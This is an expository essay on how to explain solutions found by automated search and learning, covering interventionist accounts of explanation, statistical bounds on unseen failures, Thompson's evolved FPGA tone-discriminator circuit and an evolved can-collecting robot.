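# Explaining solutions found by search and learning: why they work and where they would fail

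## What it means to explain a solution that nobody designed

A computer can search for a solution to an engineering problem by trying many candidates and keeping those that score well. Engineers and scientists have obtained electronic circuits, instrument designs, game strategies, computer programs and neural networks this way. Each is a *found solution*, meaning that an automatic process selected it for its score and no person worked out its parts. A found solution can pass every test its makers set without anyone knowing how it works. Computer scientists, engineers and philosophers of science have therefore asked what it takes to explain a found solution, and whether an explanation lets people predict where the solution will fail.

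### Search and design

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of candidates, often random ones. It scores each on the *objective*, the measured quantity that the search tries to raise or lower, and drops the low scorers. It then makes new candidates by copying the high scorers with random changes (mutation) and by swapping parts between them. This cycle repeats for many generations. In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, and every round rewrites their instructions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel writes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the final algorithm is often so long and unintuitive that people can know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm.

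Gradient descent suits candidates that consist of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, which set how strongly each of its simple units responds to the others. The procedure measures the network's error on example cases (the *loss*, L) and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient, ∇L. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

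w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a very large number of times. At no point does either procedure produce a note of what any part is for.

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* contrasts search with design, which does produce such notes. On Flint's account, a designer alternates between construction and factorisation, which means rearranging what has been built into pieces that each have a short, accurate description. For example, a programmer who has written tangled code for finding the lowest point of a curve wraps it in a function, with a label saying that it takes a curve and a starting point and returns the minimum. Colleagues can then use the function without knowing how it works inside, and a sceptic can read the code to check the label. The designer thus produces both the product and its "story". Search, for Flint, is construction without factorisation.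 The score does not depend on whether a person could follow the candidate, and most possible candidates are tangled, so search will normally return a tangled one.

Flint's illustration is a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. Few problems suit training better, because the right answer is never in doubt and examples are unlimited. Suppose the network passes every test. There is still a longest list and a largest number among the tests, and Flint would not stake lives on the network beyond them until somebody had taken it apart and understood the pieces. (Whether understanding really needs separable pieces is in dispute.)

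The contrast between designed and found solutions is one of degree, since designed software can be opaque too. Creel describes climate models that were built up piece by piece and are full of local fixes with no theoretical motive. She also describes two standard cosmology packages whose coding errors scientists discovered only when they compared the packages' outputs. A designer's explanation can be false, but it at least exists and can be checked, whereas the user of a found solution has to write one from scratch.

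### Four questions in one

"How does it work?" combines several questions that need different kinds of answers. An example from image recognition separates them. In 2015, Google researchers gradually altered images of random noise so that a network trained to name objects in pictures would more readily classify them as dumbbells. Creel recounts that the resulting pictures contained dumbbells and also the forearms and biceps lifting them.

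The researchers guessed that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm attached. If so, nothing in the objective counted against relying on the arm, which would explain why the search returned this solution. The network computes some function of the pixels in which arm-like shapes raise the score for "dumbbell". This works because people tend to photograph dumbbells while someone is lifting them, which is a fact about photographs and could not be learned from the network alone. The arm is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what makes the answer right. The solution would likely fail on pictures of a dumbbell lying on a rack or an arm lifting something else. That prediction depends on knowing both what the network computes and why this usually works, and it remains a conjecture until someone tries such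 pictures.

A complete answer to one question about a solution can leave another unanswered. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) illustrate this with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation and why the strategy suits it, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network at the level of implementation. They have every weight, can repeat any run exactly and can change any internal value, yet they typically do not know how the network performs its task. Marr's levels cover what a solution computes and why that works, but they do not cover why the search arrived at it, and they do not by themselves identify the cases where it fails.

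### The failure region, and what clean tests can show

Write ℓ(x) for the loss of a solution on a single input x, and choose a tolerance τ, the largest loss anyone is prepared to accept. The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which the loss exceeds the tolerance:

F = {x : ℓ(x) > τ}

Let D be a distribution over inputs, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. The failure rate under D is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in F. F depends only on the solution and the tolerance, but the failure rate also depends on D.

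Suppose the dumbbell network fails on every picture of a dumbbell with no arm in view, and on nothing else. One in a thousand test photographs is of this kind, so the failure rate in testing is 0.001. A sports shop then uses the network to sort its catalogue, where one picture in five shows a dumbbell alone on a plain background, so the failure rate rises to 0.2. In 10,000 pictures the shop should expect about 2,000 errors, where the testers would have expected ten, even though neither the network nor F has changed. A difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use is called *distribution shift*.

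*Validation* means checking a solution by its results on test cases, without looking at how it produces them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such test runs, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound in that sense. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule, for n above 30, when reporting series of operations without a death. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.0003, or 0.03%.

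The bound is only an upper limit, and lowering it to one failure in a million takes three million tests without a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this problem in Qwen3-8B, a language model given extra training to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. The model failed when it wrote a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs each of the original and retrained models would typically show no failures, which would cap both failure rates at about 0.15% without showing whether the retraining had helped. It had helped, but confirming this by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs. The paper's method needs fewer runs because it samples from altered versions of the model in which the failure is common, then extrapolates back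 to the unaltered model. Someone has to specify beforehand which failure to look for, but in 37 of 41 trials the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

A second limit is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tests came from. If no kind of input is more than B times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in testing. With B = 200, the ratio in the catalogue example, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that the rate in use is below 6%. If B is unknown, the tests give no bound on the rate in use, because a kind of input that never came up in testing might be common in use.

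The clean run also does not show where the failures lie. The closest statistical tool is an upper bound on the probability of failures that testers have not yet met, which does not describe those failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem like estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. Its procedure keeps a running upper bound on the probability that the next case will show a new kind of failure, and the tester may stop whenever the bound is low enough. On a collection of about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. The guarantee assumes a fixed target distribution. The method can correct for a difference between the distributions of test cases and real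 ones, but only when the ratio between the two is known and bounded.

For some purposes the number is enough, though how often is still disputed in medicine. A description would be more useful to the shop, because staff who knew that the failures were the dumbbells without arms could sort those pictures by hand. If they knew only that failures were rare in somebody else's photographs, they could do nothing until the errors appeared.

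### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

What sort of account would supply the description? A widely used answer comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that to explain something is to give information that answers a range of what-if-things-had-been-different questions about it. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The textbook treats the wire as a row of tiny charges and adds up their contributions by Coulomb's law, with the result

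E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. The formula gives the field that was measured, and it also gives the field there would have been with twice the charge or at half the distance. The same method covers a wire bent into a circle or coiled up. It shows, too, what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

Some what-if statements mislead. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, yet the barometer's fall does not explain the storm, since a drop in air pressure caused both. Woodward therefore counts only changes made by an *intervention*. An intervention on X, made to see whether Y depends on it, must be the whole reason X changes, must affect Y only through X, and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. Moving the barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions,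 and it does not affect whether a storm comes. The conditions are hard to meet in practice. If a researcher removes part of a found solution (an *ablation*) and the removal also directly disturbs neighbouring parts, a drop in performance is weak evidence of what the removed part did.

An explanation must also rest on a relation that is *invariant*, meaning it continues to hold under some range of interventions. Woodward's counterexample is the statement that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. It may be true, but putting another coin in the pocket will not turn that coin into a dime. Similarly, a record of clean tests is true of the cases collected, but it bears on a new case only if that case comes from the same source. Even an invariant relation can hold over one range of changes and break down outside it. If researchers check their account of a found solution only on inputs like the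 test cases, they leave the same inputs unchecked as the tests did. To predict where the solution will fail, the account has to stay correct on inputs nobody has tried.

Woodward takes answers to what-if questions to be sufficient for explanation as well as necessary. By that standard, the full list of a network's weights seems to be an explanation, and perhaps the best one available, because one can use it to compute what the network would output for any input. Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a related complaint in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observing that early versions of Woodward's theory can defend high-level explanations as correct but seem unable to show that they are ever better than fine-grained physical ones. For found solutions, the weakness of the list is fairly plain. It gives answers one input at a time and does not identify which are wrong,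 so mapping F with it would mean running every input and judging every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look to compression for what the list lacks. On their account, an explanation is a short description that a person can grasp and apply to new cases.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail the short description should keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* surveys a literature in which a *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organised interaction produces an effect. A drug trial can show that the drug causes recovery without revealing any mechanism. Some philosophers, including Carl Craver, want as much relevant detail as possible, while others reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Leaving detail out is risky when the aim is to find failures, because a detail that makes no difference on ordinary inputs may cause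 a failure on unusual ones.

### Transparency and explanations after the fact

*Transparency* is the degree to which people can inspect and follow a system's parts and workings. It makes an explanation possible but does not provide one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used the idea in several senses at once. They might mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that there are theoretical guarantees about how the training procedure behaves. Even a simple weighted sum can have too many terms for a person to work through in reasonable time.

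Creel objects that following one calculation from input to output does not make a system transparent, since other inputs may take other paths. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing which algorithm a system carries out (functional), how its code implements that algorithm (structural), and what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data (run). Having one kind does not guarantee having another. For example, a person can trace every unit's response to a picture in a small neural network and still be unable to explain why the network classifies pictures correctly.

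Many researchers have instead built explanations after the fact, which Lipton calls post-hoc. They leave the system as it is and produce a separate account of its outputs. One such tool, LIME, takes a single decision and fits a simple weighted sum to the system's behaviour on similar cases. For a diagnostic program, it might report that sneezing and headache without fatigue led to "flu". Creel points out that the program itself never computes that weighted sum. She still counts the report as a partial gain in transparency, because it can expose an odd association the system has learned. Lipton is warier, because an account tuned to satisfy people may be plausible but misleading, and one fitted around a single case may change greatly when the input changes slightly.

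The most relevant example for predicting failures is one Flint takes from medical prediction. Researchers trained a neural network so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would approximate its outputs. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on 85 to 90% of test cases. On the rest, the tree gave the opposite answer, so it didn't help explain what the network had done. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. Two procedures can agree on every tested input and still differ on a new one, but if their steps also match, there is some reason to expect them to keep agreeing.

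Even a correct account of the steps can leave out the machine that carries them out. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping single bits. An engineer couldn't find that error by reading the algorithm or the code, and would need to know about the hardware and the particular run. The same is true of any found solution that exists as a physical object, because the search scored the object's behaviour, which may depend on properties missing from any diagram of it.

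## An evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit that separated a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using very few parts. Its behaviour depended on the physics of the chip it ran on, and at first Thompson could only speculate about how it worked. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of how the circuit worked but left one step unexplained. The analysis still gave them reason to think one serious kind of failure was very unlikely.

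### The chip, the task and the search

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 by 64 cells, and let the search configure a 10 by 10 corner. (A popular account, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, gives 10 by 10 as the size of the whole chip.) Each cell could compute a simple logical function of up to three of its four neighbours' signals and pass on the result, or just relay a neighbour's signal. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each candidate circuit, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible strings.

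The output was supposed to be 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other. Both tones were square waves, so each pulse lasted 500 microseconds (µs) in the 1 kHz input and 50 µs in the 10 kHz input. A circuit with a clock could easily tell them apart by counting ticks, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done that way. A signal crosses one cell in under 5 nanoseconds (ns), so it could pass through all 100 cells in turn within half a microsecond, a hundredth of the shorter pulse.

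The search was a fairly standard genetic algorithm that began with 50 random bit strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Parents exchanged segments with probability 0.7, and mutation flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

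fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ₁ iₜ − k₂ Σ₁₀ iₜ |

where iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst t, Σ₁ sums the five readings for 1 kHz, Σ₁₀ sums the five for 10 kHz, and k₁ and k₂ are calibration constants. The formula rewards any difference in average voltage between the tones, in either direction. Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without them, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score and the search never got past them. Earlier experiments had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and they failed, because that measure gave no credit for very small improvements.

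The best of the 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 V whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied the input, and by generation 1,100 its output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone while still copying the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone, with very strange waveforms. (Thompson's score measured voltages, not a success rate, although Damn Interesting gives a success rate of over 50% for this generation.) Thompson thought that a digital designer would find the waveforms at generation 2,550 absurd. By generation 2,800 the polarity had reversed, which the formula allows. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the result. Testing 50 candidates for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes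 about two weeks, and the whole run took two to three.

The odd waveforms arose because nothing in Thompson's objective favoured circuits that follow the rules of digital design. A logic gate is physically an amplifier with very high gain, whose output normally moves quickly to one of two extremes. Designers treat those extremes as 0 and 1, and they follow rules that keep this description accurate, such as letting feedback loops act only at set moments.

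### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, clamped each one by fixing its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped. Repeating this gave the largest set of cells that Thompson could clamp at once without changing the circuit's behaviour. The working circuit had 32 cells. (Hacker News commenter rkagerer repeats a figure of 37 gates, which does not match the paper.) Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need much more silicon for the job, but conceded that a genius might prove otherwise.

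In one corner of the grid, clamping any single cell lowered the score too little for the program to detect, even though these tests ran longer than the ones used during evolution. The program therefore clamped all the cells there, and the circuit's performance clearly suffered. Thompson finished the search by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp. Anyone who ablates parts one at a time can wrongly dismiss a group of parts that matter jointly.

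The circuit also contained some cells that had no path of connections to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Thompson shaded them grey in the diagram, and they became known as "grey cells". Clamping most of them had only a slight effect, such as a few stray pulses or a small delay before the output switched, but clamping one in the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. In 1996 Thompson suggested that they acted through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Retellings such as rkagerer's present the electromagnetic explanation as fact, but the later analysis points to a more ordinary cause.

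### The analyst's methods

Thompson and Layzell thought the right tools for analysing such a circuit resembled those of neuroscience as much as those of electronic engineering. The search had fitted the circuit's behaviour to a specification, so an analyst who watches it work normally learns little beyond that specification. To learn how it works inside, the analyst has to probe it or observe it under abnormal conditions, such as unusual inputs, heat, a different supply voltage or disabled parts.

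Their list also includes methods other than probing. Ordinary circuit mathematics may work on some parts even when the whole is intractable. Simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from different components, shows how much it depends on the original hardware. Power consumption and radio emissions can reveal activity inside a chip without a probe, which can disturb the circuit. Two of the methods are available only because the circuit evolved. One is to examine its ancestors, in which a new behaviour may still be crude and easy to recognise. The other is to compare it with slightly different high-scoring circuits in the same population.

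### Timing a pulse with nothing moving

At input frequencies between the two tones, the output flickered between fully high and fully low rather than settling at a voltage in between. This suggested that it might be possible to describe at least part of the circuit in digital terms. Thompson and Layzell therefore assumed, for the time being, that every cell behaved as a logic gate, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram in three parts, A, B and C.

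The diagram contained feedback loops that break the rules of digital design, so the researchers had reason to distrust it. But in many of its gates, one input can determine the output alone. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the other input. According to the diagram, a high input to the circuit sets off a cascade through such gates that breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 ns, all the gates there reach fixed values, which they keep until the input falls. Part C, which supplies the output, is a loop that feeds its value back to itself, so it can hold that value.

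Bench tests showed that the output changed only immediately after the input fell, and that a single pulse was enough to change it, although evolution had never required this. A 50 µs pulse, half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone, sent the output high, and a 500 µs pulse sent it low. The output reached the right level within 200 ns of the end of the pulse. The time between pulses made no difference.

The circuit was still for all but the first few tens of nanoseconds of the pulse, yet its output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had been. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and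 none of these signals changed during a pulse. To check for spikes too brief to show up at the pin, they built a detector out of two spare cells, and it found none in any loop. These methods have different weaknesses and they agree, so the finding is fairly secure.

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with widely varied delays and stray capacitances, but could not reproduce the behaviour. The simulations did confirm that the circuit stops switching within tens of nanoseconds. They also built the circuit from separate chips, imitating how the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version didn't work either. Both the simulated and rebuilt circuits had the right logic and roughly the right timing, so the original probably stored the pulse length using a property of its silicon that the other two lacked.

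### The first ancestor that discriminated

Next they went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them made changes such as switching which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function ignored. An explanation based only on logic gates, however complete, would therefore have predicted the same behaviour for both circuits and been wrong about one of them.

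Similar oscillations appeared inside part A of the final circuit, and they let Thompson and Layzell describe most of each cycle. When the input rises, the gates go to their fixed state. While the input stays high, something in the silicon changes slowly. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate from an initial state that depends on how far that change has gone. Parts B and C use the resulting difference in the first 100 ns of oscillation to settle on a steady output, which C mostly maintains until the end of the next pulse. Thompson and Layzell understood this last stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

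The same simulation also explains the grey cells. The delays on the connections from A to B and C are crucial, and every grey cell is on or next to those connections. Changing the delays in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. It seems that the grey cells fine-tune the timing of signals passing nearby, and that their own outputs play no part in the circuit's behaviour. The clamping test alone could not have shown this, because clamping a cell also altered its surroundings. Woodward's conditions on interventions are meant to exclude this kind of problem.

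The slow change during the pulse was the only step that remained unexplained, so the claim that nobody knows how the circuit works is true only of that step. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating signals of any kind, gates hovering between 0 and 1 (metastability), and the chip heating itself. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance charges or discharges while the input is high, but they could not confirm it.

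### A failure they could argue against

Each candidate was tested for five seconds, but an engineer who wanted to use the winner would need to know how it would behave over months and years. By the rule of three, it would have to run without a fault for about three years to bring the upper limit on a steady failure rate down to one a year. Long-term behaviour was a particular concern here because even simple systems with feedback can run regularly for a long time and then change abruptly with no outside cause, which the genetic algorithm's short tests would not detect.

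Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was "highly unlikely" because the gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, which happens a thousand times a second with one tone and ten thousand times with the other. Each reset erases whatever the loops were doing before, so an irregularity cannot build up in them over many cycles. The argument requires the gates to be static during the pulse, which Thompson and Layzell had checked in several ways, but it does not require knowing what stores the pulse length.

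The argument makes spontaneous misbehaviour implausible, but it has limits. If the tone stops and the input stays low, the resets stop too. The reset also applies to the gates, whereas the pulse length must be stored in something other than their logical values, and nobody had identified what. Ageing or slow drift in that part of the silicon could still change which frequencies the circuit separates. The effects of the environment have to be tested by experiment.

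### Heat, cold and other chips

Thompson had already measured the effect of temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take five degrees. At 31°C, the output was steadily high above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones were both well within the steady ranges. A 60-watt light bulb beside the chip heated the case to 43°C, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening cooled the case to 23.5°C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone began to show brief pulses. Heating shifted the response curve towards higher frequencies and cooling towards lower ones, far enough that one of the tones no longer gave a steady output.

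This failure is gradual and its direction is known, whereas a conventional digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature up to its limit and then fails abruptly. Thompson was not surprised by the drift, because the circuit has no time reference except the natural behaviour of its components, and their resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature. Even a rough idea of the mechanism was enough to show that temperature changes would cause trouble, but the temperatures at which trouble began had to be measured.

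Chips of the same model also differ slightly, and Thompson expected a circuit that relied on such fine details to perform worse when moved. He first loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson and Layzell reported degraded performance, not total failure, on a second chip of the same type.

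A circuit can also depend on things outside the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a separate experiment in which Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator. The winning circuit picked up the hum radiated by a nearby computer and passed it to the measuring equipment, instead of generating an oscillation itself. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, treat it as an example of how new sensors can evolve. Knowing this mechanism is enough to predict a failure exactly, because the signal should vanish when someone switches off the computer.

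### Evolving for more than one chip

In 1996 Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) describes a trial with five chips, which further evolved the final population from the original run. The chips were held at the extremes of a specified range of conditions, which covered temperature, power supply, output load, position on the chip, and differences in manufacture, packaging and electronic surroundings. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Because this method still validates circuits on a sample of chips, it doesn't guarantee that they will work on other chips.

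*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a later experiment that again scored candidates under a range of conditions, but this time supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, although the experiment had not required a digital design. No simulation had done this for the original circuit. A likely reason is that a circuit relying on the stray properties of one chip would have scored badly on the others, so the search favoured circuits that the standard digital description fits. If so, varying the test conditions can make a found solution easier to explain as well as more reliable. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one circuit, and the clock may have been the cause instead of the varied conditions.

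In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory instead reran the search on the hardware itself as the temperature changed, and recovered the circuits' function at up to 280°C. This method does not require an explanation of the circuit, but something has to detect when the circuit fails, and the equipment must do without it while the search runs.

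### Repeating the experiment

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports the same sensitivities in evolved FPGA oscillators, whose frequencies varied with temperature and with the individual piece of silicon. The work then became hard to continue because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that those chips had a published configuration format, but manufacturers afterwards kept theirs secret. Research of this kind became practical again only after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

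Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator on an iCE40 and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. These failures are much worse than the ones Thompson saw, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since this oscillator was unsteady even on its own chip, where its frequency strayed as much as 100 Hz from the target.

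Researchers were still trying to repeat the tone experiment in 2021. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports success on an iCE40, with a set-up that can test new configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier ones. In *Evolution in materio*, Harding and Miller (2004) evolved a tone discriminator in liquid crystal, which has no logic gates. A new run in a new medium produces a new circuit, so its success cannot settle what stored the pulse length in Thompson's chip.

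## Whether the parts of a solution have separate jobs: an evolved robot and a picture of a skull

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because its behaviour depended on properties of the silicon that were not in any diagram. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used a genetic algorithm to evolve a program of 243 readable rules that steers a simulated robot called Robby. The program has no hidden physics, but it is still hard to say why the best evolved programs score so well. The philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, attribute this to a lack of *modularity*. A system is modular if people can change one part with limited and traceable effects on the others.

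### A robot with 243 rules

Robby collects soda cans on a 10-by-10 grid. It senses only its own square and the four squares next to it, and it has no memory. Each of the five squares can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. A strategy assigns one of seven actions to each situation: move north, south, east or west, move in a random direction, try to pick up a can, or do nothing. That makes 7²⁴³, or about 10²⁰⁵, possible strategies.

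The genetic algorithm writes each strategy as a string of 243 digits. It runs the strategy on grids with randomly scattered cans, for 200 steps each, and gives a higher score the more cans the robot collects on average. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated Mitchell's experiment, the best evolved strategies overtook one written by a person after about 800 generations, and finally scored 480 points to its 420. (The conference version of the paper, *Evolution and Modularity* (2013), gives the hand-written strategy 440.)

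In some of the best strategies, the robot sometimes walks away from a can in its own square instead of picking it up, which looks like a mistake. Four simplified rules, made up for illustration, show how this can help. In all four, the squares to the north and south are empty.

| Rule | Own square | West | East | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | can | can | can | move west |
| B | can | empty | can | pick up |
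| C | empty | empty | can | move east |
| D | can | empty | empty | pick up |

Suppose three cans lie in a row from west to east and the robot stands on the middle one. Rule A moves it west, where rule B makes it pick up the can. The middle can is still there to the east, so rule C moves the robot back and rule B makes it pick up that can. Rule C then moves it east again, and rule D makes it pick up the last can. The robot has collected three cans in six steps. If rule A had been "pick up", the robot would have taken the middle can and then, say, the western one. The eastern can would then have been two squares away, beyond the range of the sensors, and the robot can't remember where it was. Leaving the middle can in place makes up for the missing memory, because the can marks the way back.

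Nobody could judge rule A by reading it alone, because its value depends on rules B and C, and theirs depends on it. Suppose a mutation changes rule B to "move east". With rule A in place, the robot steps back and forth between two squares until time runs out. If rule A is "pick up" instead, the mutation makes no difference to this row of cans, because the robot never reaches the situation that rule B covers.

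The evolved strategies are messier than this example. In one robot from generation 1,500, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found several versions of the marker trick, each for slightly different surroundings, and concluded that these versions had evolved independently. The same robot also had a behaviour they compare to a vacuum cleaner. When much of the grid is empty, it follows the outer walls, turns inwards when it detects a can, clears the area, using markers where possible, and returns to the south wall. The two behaviours share rules, so changing one also disturbs the other.

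### The argument from modularity

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen draw a general conclusion from the robot. Their argument has three premises:

1. To understand something is to be able to make correct inferences about what would happen if things were different.
2. People can make such inferences about a system's parts only if the system is modular, and the account they use divides it up in the same way.
3. Selection can produce solutions that are not modular.

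It follows that some evolved solutions are beyond the understanding of unaided people.

The first premise builds on Woodward's account of explanation. Taken strictly, it sets a test that anyone with a copy of the simulator could pass by changing a rule, rerunning the trials and reading the new score. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this and say that a person and a computer together may understand what the person alone can't. This concession limits the conclusion a good deal. The person would still have to use the computer to run every case they wanted to know about, and a full list of a network's weights has the same weakness as an explanation.

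The argument for requiring modularity is that changing one part may alter others in ways the account leaves out, which would make its predictions wrong. This is convincing for questions about changing parts, but many what-if questions are about changing inputs, and some of these can be answered even when the parts aren't modular. Thompson and Layzell's tone circuit was full of feedback loops, but they could still argue that it would not drift into misbehaviour, because every rising input reset its gates. Robby's rules are perfectly modular in the sense that changing one leaves the other 242 unchanged, but people can't infer from a single rule how much it contributes to the score.

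One reply is that people can understand the robot at a middle level, between single rules and the whole strategy, through descriptions such as "it leaves cans as markers" and "it follows the walls". Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen answer that these habits have no rules of their own, and that leaving a can helps only because the rest of the navigation happens to suit it. They consider the interaction so strong that inferring the effect of altering one habit is next to impossible. However, they report no measurement of its strength, and people can still use the middle-level description to make some predictions, for example that the marker trick would be useless on a grid where no two cans lie near each other.

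It also helps investigate why their best robot's average score collapsed when they added a few walls at random places. One possible cause is that the robot steers by walls, so it will also steer by a stray one. The rule table suggests another. On a grid with only outer walls, the robot can have a wall on one side, or on two adjacent sides in a corner, but never on opposite sides, and its own square is never a wall. Only 128 of the 243 situations can therefore occur. The search never tested the rules for the other 115, so their actions are accidental. Stray walls make up to 34 of those situations possible. If the rule for one of them sends the robot into a wall, the robot will stay where it is, meet the same situation again and repeat the move until time runs out. Neither cause is confirmed, but an engineer could have listed the 34 untested rules before adding any walls, without understanding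 the whole strategy.

### Selecting for separate parts

The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts living things, which are strikingly modular, with the products of genetic algorithms, which are usually tangled. For example, protein subunits keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and altering certain genes turns a fly's antennae into legs. One proposed explanation for the difference comes from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved networks towards goals that kept changing but were always built from the same sub-goals. The networks tended to become modular, presumably because a module can adapt to a change in its own sub-goal without disturbing the rest.

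Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks under a fixed goal by penalising connections. The networks had eight inputs, like a retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both sides showed a target pattern. A designer would probably check each side separately and then combine the answers. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less total wiring, though wiring counted in only a quarter of selection decisions.

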